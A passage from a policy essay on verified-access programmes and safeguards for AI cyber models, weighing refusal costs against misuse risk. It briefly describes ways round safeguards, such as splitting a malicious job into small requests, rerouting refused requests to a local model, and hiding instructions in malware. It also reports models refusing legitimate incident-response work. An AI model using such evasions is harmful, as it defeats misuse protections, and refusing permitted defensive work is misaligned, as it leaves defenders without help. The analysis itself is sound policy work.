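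Another complaint is better supported, because OpenAI has admitted the error behind it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user says he had been approved for more than a month when a fault removed his access. OpenAI asked him to verify again and found him ineligible. The company has since apologised for a technical problem that removed approved individuals, but it makes them reapply under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee that they'll get back in. It may have had good grounds for finding him ineligible, but he can't find out, because its support staff can't explain the checks behind a verification decision. They can't overturn the decision either.

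In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Yasser Alenezi says he is a certified bug hunter working with Bug Bounty SA and that OpenAI's check of his national ID or passport kept failing. Another user had similar trouble on Windows and Android but got through on an iPhone, which suggests a technical fault. Nothing in the thread shows that Alenezi's check failed because of his nationality.

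Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This helps an applicant who uploaded the wrong document more than one who doesn't know what was wrong. Anthropic also keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. AI safety researchers objected to the same phrase in 2024. Both companies could tell an applicant whether the problem was her identity, her country or the work she described without revealing their detection methods.

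The clearest case of exclusion by country followed the June export order, when approved US organisations got Mythos 5 back at least four days before Glasswing partners in other countries. The delay did little harm, but it showed foreign partners that their access depended on a government they couldn't vote for or easily appeal to.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Organisations with lobbyists or a contact at Anthropic presumably had an advantage, though nobody has shown that lobbying changed a decision.

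The developers also sell security products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes an OpenAI tool that attacks a customer's web applications and tests the repairs. Penetration-testing companies sell the same service, and they need OpenAI's approval to use its best cyber models. There's no evidence that OpenAI has refused a company because it was a competitor, but without published rejection figures, outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

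### Biology and DNA orders

Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. A university with Defense Access can study malware with Mythos, but the biology classifier still applies to its virologists. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced a separate Life Sciences Verification Program in September, which offers vetted people and organisations a more permissive version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has good reason to keep the two programs separate, since a certificate in penetration testing doesn't show that someone can handle a pathogen safely.

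Companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers for much longer. A scientist sends a supplier a genetic sequence and receives the molecule by post. This service saves vaccine researchers a lot of work, but it could also help someone rebuild a virus. The US health department published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Under the guidance, suppliers should compare each order with the sequences of dangerous agents and check who is buying.

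For an ordinary order, the supplier mainly needs the buyer's name, billing and delivery addresses, and institution. If the sequence matches something dangerous, the supplier also asks what the buyer wants the DNA for, checks whether the answer fits her past research, and may contact the person responsible for safety at her institution. Warning signs include a buyer who is evasive about her purpose or wants unusual delivery arrangements.

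The deeper check therefore applies mostly to risky orders, and someone buying the gene for a fluorescent protein shouldn't have to explain her professional background. AI companies do something similar by allowing everyday security work on their public models. But an AI developer approves an account before it knows what the user will ask, whereas a DNA supplier knows what it is about to ship.

Affiliation checks are easiest for a professor at a well-known university. A community laboratory, where amateurs share equipment, may have no safety officer for a DNA supplier to call. A new company has no publications, and a supplier in Boston may not know how to confirm that a small institute in Malawi is genuine. Such buyers could plausibly wait longer or be refused more often. But suppliers don't routinely publish how many orders they delay or reject, and there appear to be no good figures for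 any of these groups. Even records of late deliveries to poorer countries wouldn't show that the checks were responsible, because customs and payment problems could also delay orders.

### The case for strict checks

Every approved account gives its user a model with looser safeguards, so attackers have already targeted these programmes. Rival companies that copied Claude through fraudulent accounts would probably be willing to forge business documents too. Justicz gained access with a photo of his licence, and an attacker with a stolen licence might have done the same.

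Suppose that one in every 1,000 approved applicants is an attacker with false credentials. A programme with 200 members would have about an 18% chance of including at least one attacker, while a programme with 10,000 would include about ten. The larger programme would also help 50 times as many defenders, so the ratio of defenders to attackers would be the same. Widening access is therefore worthwhile if each attacker can do only limited damage, but not if a single attacker can cause a catastrophe. This supports fairly open access to malware analysis and strict limits on tools for attacking power grids, which is roughly how both companies arrange their tiers.

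Besides using a false identity, a thief can take over a real member's account. OpenAI's hardware key is a good defence, since someone who steals a password still can't sign in without the physical key. Anthropic makes Defense Access members replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it won't allow long-lived keys. The seven-day rule would have cut short the three-week use of one stolen Claude key, though a thief can do serious damage within hours.

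Neither measure stops an insider. A tester at an approved company has a real identity and a real key, and background checks can miss insiders here just as they can under the select agent rules. Monitoring is the best available protection, which is a reasonable argument for making members accept data retention. The limits of 75 and 25 users also help because they leave fewer people to monitor.

All this justifies strict checks only if the restricted model offers attackers much more than they could get elsewhere. Tests by the evaluation company Vals suggest that the difference is now small for some work. In simulated attacks on company networks, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack with DeepSeek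 cost $2 to $3 in usage, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. An attacker whom OpenAI turns away could therefore still do most of these tasks more cheaply with DeepSeek.

The same results weaken the complaint that exclusion leaves honest researchers helpless, since the university laboratory can use DeepSeek too. But two benchmarks can't show how the models compare at finding new flaws in well-tested software, which may be where the restricted models are furthest ahead. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the 5 November announcement of the company's newest cyber model, calls the model a major leap in security research. OpenAI offers it only to some of the organisations in Daybreak Red.

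### Whether a lead for big defenders protects small ones

The most ambitious argument for a narrow programme is that outsiders benefit without joining. If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer. Anthropic described Glasswing as a chance for the organisations behind the world's most critical software to repair it before attackers had similar models.

Early results give this some support. Fernholz reports that OpenAI used its new cyber model to find 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and prepared patches. It also found 81 new flaws in Firefox. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic's Mythos found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. These results come from the companies that sell the models, and a potential issue in the kernel may turn out to be harmless.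 Still, a hospital that uses Linux and Firefox gets the repairs without applying for access to the models.

An organization benefits from software repairs only when it installs them. A browser usually updates itself, but a hospital may have to test a patch before putting it on a machine that controls a scanner, and a two-person security team can test only a limited number. If large companies publish hundreds of repairs at once, the team falls further behind, while attackers learn from each repair. Giving big defenders a head start could even increase the danger to slow patchers for a while. Fernholz notes that defenders can feel the AI companies have created more work for them than they have the resources to do.

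Google and Microsoft will never look for flaws in the appointment system that a local contractor wrote for the hospital in 2011, or check the hospital for a badly configured login server or an old password that still works. The hospital has to find those problems itself or pay someone to do it.

The hospital has some options. Anthropic's public models can review code and patch known problems without special approval, and Defense Access is available on the plan Anthropic sells to small teams. On that plan, the looser safeguards apply to every user, so the hospital would have to trust them all or give the security staff a separate account. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that its scanning product could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in a customer's code and suggest repairs. The customer sees the findings but can't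 give the model instructions, which makes misuse harder. Otto reported that customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with the product in three weeks when it still ran on Opus 4.8. But Anthropic offered the Mythos scans only to customers on its Enterprise plan.

Small organisations often hire an outside company to look after their security, so the company's access matters more than their own. Membership of Anthropic's programme covers work on a member's own systems, and a security company needs separate approval for each service it sells. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications for services in which the security company's staff run the model and give customers only the finished work. By December, it was also accepting some defensive products that customers operate themselves, provided those customers can't direct the model. OpenAI doesn't allow members to use Daybreak for customers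 and sends security companies to a separate partner programme.

Subsidies help a few organisations directly. Anthropic offered US state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments (Hoodline, 2026). That would fund 150 awards at the full $100,000, in a country with roughly 90,000 local governments. The programme also includes weekly training, which may help a town with one IT employee more than the credits do. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source software could reach far more people, because repairing one library protects every program that uses it.

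Justicz's discovery counts against keeping such programmes narrow. He found a flaw that put many servers at risk, though he didn't work for a security company, a bank or the software's maintainers. An invitation-only programme for the most important companies would almost certainly have left him out, and the people running those servers would have been less safe. He also found the flaw with a lower tier of access and an older model, so much of the benefit of verified access may not require giving anyone the most dangerous tools.

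## Other ways to reduce the burden on defenders

Security teams still need to analyse malware even if they never applied for verified access or a developer turned them down. Developers and governments could help these teams in other ways, for example by writing better refusal rules or letting restrictions expire. Most of these remedies are still proposals, but a few were used to some extent in 2025 and 2026.

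### Judging what a request would do

Linder and colleagues want models to judge a request by its technical content. To show why, they gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introductions. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files whose names suggest passwords, download them, and delete the last 24 hours of activity logs. All three refused the request with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other.

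Security experts then rated the actions, ignoring the introductions. They judged that a model that complied would carry out core steps of a theft, with potentially moderate harm, and that the work took little skill and was rarely needed by defenders. By those ratings, the models should have refused the plain version too, so here the framework would lead to one more refusal. I think the models were still right to refuse the malicious version. An admission of bad intent deserves more weight than a claim of good intent, because an attacker has every reason to invent a good purpose and almost none to invent a bad one.

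The framework should help defenders most when a request sounds dangerous but adds little to an attack. Irregular, the company behind the framework, says in its summary *Same Request, Different Outcome* that the aim is to compare a request's value for attack with its value for defence, instead of asking only whether the request is offensive. The invented ratings below show how this could work for three requests about one captured malware sample.

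| Request | Help to an attacker | Value to defence | How often defenders ask | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what the sample does and which servers it contacts | Minimal | Significant | Often | Answer |
| Write a working copy of its exploit to test the hospital's servers | Meaningful | Moderate | Occasionally | Answer if the user can prove authority |
| Change the sample so that antivirus software misses it | Meaningful | Small | Rarely | Refuse, except for approved testers |

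A developer that rates requests by risk still has to decide which ones to refuse. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies. Under the strictest, a model would refuse anything above low risk, including a request to review a company's internet address settings and suggest safer ones. They accept that this policy would block a lot of useful work. Their ratings also came from people, who sometimes disagreed, whereas a developer would need a program to rate millions of requests. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a program, so its false-positive rate is unknown. The program also wouldn't catch an attacker who splits a job into smaller requests, as GTG-1002 did.

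Milner and Weinberger argue in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* that safeguards should also take account of the user, the environment and the user's authority, though they warn developers not to accept claims of authority at face value. A developer could verify the environment by providing it. For example, a customer could upload malware to an isolated workspace on the developer's servers, where the model couldn't reach or attack any other system. But an attacker could still read the model's explanation of the malware and use it elsewhere.

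Verified access lets users prove they are authorized, and OpenAI already considers both that proof and the content of their requests. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, Daybreak Blue runs without the separate cyber screening used on OpenAI's standard service, but the model may still refuse highly dual-use requests. This combination is sensible, although someone who takes over a member's account also gains that member's authorization.

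### Access during an emergency

In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes a popular AI programming tool, had much the same trouble as Hugging Face. Attackers broke into one of its old systems and may have exposed keys that customers had stored for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* dates the breach to the night of 16 October.

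OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad said the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours while his team ran its own AI agents in response. The models helped at first but began refusing when the investigation reached possibly malicious code, according to SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean report that relays Axios. OpenCode then got access to Daybreak Blue. Raad said this improved the team's ability to investigate, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which cites TechCrunch.

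This is useful evidence because the same team worked on the same incident with and without the looser safeguards. But it is one founder's account, and he didn't say how much time was lost. OpenCode had access by about 20 October, when Axios published the story, so it waited four days at most. That is quick for vetting, but the attack lasted only 48 hours. Even if Anthropic met its two-day target, defenders would get an answer only as such an attack ended.

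In an emergency access scheme, staff would have to decide on applications within an hour or so. The scheme could grant access for perhaps 72 hours, limit it to explaining code and logs, and have staff review every request afterwards. No major developer appears to offer this.

The main danger of emergency access is impersonation. An intruder who controls a victim's email could request access in the victim's name. And if the developer loosened the safeguards on every key in the victim's account, anyone who had stolen one would benefit too. The developer should therefore telephone a contact the organisation registered before the attack, and issue that person a new key. A hospital without a registered contact would still have to wait, but registering one takes much less work than joining a full programme.

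### Publishing both error rates

Campbell complains that safety tests have measured "only half of the risk surface", because they count the attacks a model refuses but not the legitimate work it refuses. Developers could publish both rates for each kind of task, measured on the same version of the safeguards. Anthropic has released both kinds of figures for Fable 5, but they cover different classifiers. The figure of under 5% of sessions is for the launch classifiers, while the figure of over 99% is how often a later classifier blocked a single technique.

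The earlier example shows why both rates matter. Its classifier blocks 95% of 10 malicious requests and 5% of 990 legitimate ones. Suppose a stricter classifier blocks 97% of the malicious requests and 20% of the legitimate ones. On average, it stops 0.2 more malicious requests and blocks 148.5 more legitimate ones. That is about 740 more legitimate requests blocked for each additional malicious one, which would be hard to justify for fraud but might be acceptable for pandemic viruses. If a developer published only the rise from 95% to 97%, the stricter classifier would look like a simple improvement.

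Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by auditing how often models refuse their requests. A hospital, for example, could save its requests from past incidents and run them again whenever the developer updates the model, since an update can change what the model refuses. But the hospital has no attackers' requests to test, so it can't measure how much misuse the same safeguards stop.

A developer could make its figures look good by choosing easy harmless questions and crude attacks. An independent tester with private questions would be more trustworthy. Very detailed results could also show attackers which tasks have the weakest filters, so developers should probably report results by broad category, such as malware analysis, and leave out the wording that gets past them.

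Users also need a way to contest a refusal. They could mark a blocked request as legitimate, staff could review it, and the developer could publish how many refusals it overturned. Appeals would rarely help during an attack, but they would give the developer examples for retraining its classifier. Attackers would also file appeals to learn where the limits are. They would learn less if the developer gave only its decision and not what triggered the refusal, but then honest users wouldn't know how to reword their requests.

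### Models that defenders run themselves

A security team that runs an open-weight model doesn't have to prove anything to the developer. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that openness makes AI safer, and that society should focus more on responsible use than on making the tool itself safe. A hospital can enforce responsible use by logging what its staff ask and dismissing anyone who misuses the model, but these measures don't work on an anonymous criminal with a downloaded copy. Since the criminal can get a copy anyway, the hospital adds almost no risk by using the model too. The serious risk comes from the developer's earlier decision to publish the weights.

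Cisco Talos describes four ways to arrange this:

- **Own hardware.** The team controls both the model and its rules, but buying the processors can take months.
- **Rented hardware.** Companies such as Baseten and Together AI run a model of the customer's choice without adding refusals of their own. Dedicated machines are often scarce, though, and shared ones may bring back the filters.
- **Automatic rerouting.** A program watches for refusals from a hosted model and sends the blocked requests to a smaller model that the team controls.
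- **A shared model.** An industry group pays for one model and sets its rules. Talos considers this the most speculative option, because members would have to agree on those rules and might all need the model during the same attack.

Rerouting looks the most practical for a small team, but insiders could abuse it. If a disgruntled employee asks for ransomware and the hosted model refuses, the program will pass his request to a model that may comply. The hospital should therefore let only its security staff use the second model, and log their requests. A shared model would also allow some oversight, since the industry group could monitor its members, but Talos doesn't report that any group has built one.

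Setting up a local model safely also takes work. Milner and Weinberger point out that a team has to vet the model and the operating system and software libraries it runs on. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, warns that badly governed AI can create new ways to attack a system, for example when the AI has too much access or relies on untrusted input. A malware sample is untrusted input, and its author could hide instructions to the model in the code. The model that reads it should therefore have no passwords and no connection to the hospital's other systems.

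### Releasing capabilities to defenders first

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed "differential access", or shaping who gets powerful cyber tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that developers promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the riskiest to everyone except selected defenders. The report's groups of defenders include "keystone" organisations that many others depend on, and critical organisations with weak security, such as many hospitals.

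One of its schemes was a rapid response force of keystone defenders who would use AI to test and repair important software. Project Glasswing did something very similar a year later. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which they had named as suitable members, all became partners. This makes Glasswing a fair test of the idea, though it doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from them.

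OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that the European Union's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that fixes now exist for all four. In a separate review that used several models to check 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. This suggests that the models didn't overwhelm maintainers with false alarms, though OpenAI doesn't say how many possible flaws went unassessed.

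Poland's national response team found six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the manufacturer fixed them. The team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, so in this case early access helped defenders catch up with attackers rather than get ahead of them. None of these results shows how many of the flaws a public model would have found.

Ee and Kraprayoon now think that giving defenders access is the easier part, because a hospital also needs people who can supervise a new tool. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit those organisations, and send engineers to install them. They cite a US health research programme spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, with a simulated hospital for testing. OpenAI has announced a smaller effort with an information-sharing group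 for American state and local governments. It will give an initial group of public bodies and water systems access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A subsidy that pays for one scan with Mythos might therefore pay for 25 with a cheaper model, which could be better value for a hospital whose main problems are old passwords and missing patches. They also recommend developing AI systems that suggest other protections for operators that can't install a patch, such as a power company that can't shut down a control system.

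The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for the best tools. Ee and Kraprayoon concede that managed access delays benefits, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes developers' claims harder to check. The wait is easier to justify if the first users' fixes reach everyone else and the wait has a known end date.

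### Restrictions that expire

A government could write an end date into a restriction, so that it lapses unless officials publish reasons for renewing it. This would help when attackers have found a substitute but defenders still have to obey the restriction. Open-weight models trail hosted ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a government restricted a fixed level of cyber capability for 38 months, as long as the pause on gain-of-function funding lasted, defenders would have to go without that capability for about 31 to 34 months after attackers could download it.

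A duty to review a restriction is weaker than an expiry date, because the restriction continues while officials deliberate. That is how *Brucella* stayed on the select agent list from the first notice in 2020 until 2025. With an expiry date, the restriction ends unless officials renew it. That suits a limit on an AI model whose lead over open-weight models will probably shrink, but it would be reckless for smallpox, which would be just as dangerous after the restriction expired.

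Nobody appears to have tested expiry dates on AI restrictions. Officials might renew them automatically, as legislatures often do with temporary powers, or companies might stall until the date passes. A six-month term would fit the current lag, provided that officials had to report before each renewal whether an open-weight model can now do the same work, how many legitimate users the restriction affected, and what misuse it probably prevented. Officials may need to keep some of the evidence secret, but an independent reviewer with a security clearance could read it.

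### Controls on materials

In biology, a government can control the materials an attacker needs and leave more of the information unrestricted. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes building a screening model into the equipment that makes DNA. The model would compare every requested sequence with a regularly updated database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a toxin gene or an unusual combination. This could catch someone who makes DNA on his own machine instead of ordering it from a supplier. AI models could then refuse fewer of a vaccine scientist's questions about a virus, because the equipment would still screen any attempt to make the virus's DNA.

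Such a check would interrupt far fewer people than a classifier that screens every biology question, since most people who ask about a virus never try to make one. It would still produce false positives. A scientist developing an antivenom may need the gene for a snake toxin, and someone would have to confirm her purpose. Nouri reports no trial of the check. An attacker might tamper with the machine, split a sequence into pieces too short to recognise, or design a sequence that isn't in the database, and a state weapons programme could build a machine without the check. So screening is a stronger reason to relax safeguards on ordinary biology than on the most dangerous instructions.

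Malware has no equivalent bottleneck, because attackers can copy it instantly and need no special materials. The closest substitutes are the defences Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as email filters.

### The hospital's malware sample

If the analyst captures the scrambled script tonight and her hospital hasn't joined any programme, the remedies would affect her differently from the man who bought the same script.

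| Remedy | For the analyst | For the man |
|---|---|---|
| Judging content | She gets an explanation | He gets one too, but no help changing the script |
| Emergency access | She gets fuller help within an hour if the hospital registered a contact | Nothing, unless he impersonates a victim |
| Published error rates | No help tonight, but the hospital could have chosen a model that seldom refuses malware analysis | He can look for the model with the weakest safeguards |
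| A local model | She can start at once if the hospital prepared one | No change, because he can download the same model |
| Defender-first release | Someone may already have fixed the flaw that the script exploits | He waits months for an equivalent model |
| Expiry dates | Helps only if a government restriction caused the refusal | He regains access on the same day |
| Controls on materials | No change | No change |

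Judging content is the only remedy that would help her tonight without preparation by the hospital, but it also helps the man a little. Once he knows what each part of the script does, he can ask an open-weight model to rewrite the part that antivirus software recognises. A developer that answers her has to accept this. Open-weight models can already explain such scripts, so refusing her would protect very few people. Refusing would make more sense if few criminals could understand their own tools without a hosted model's help.
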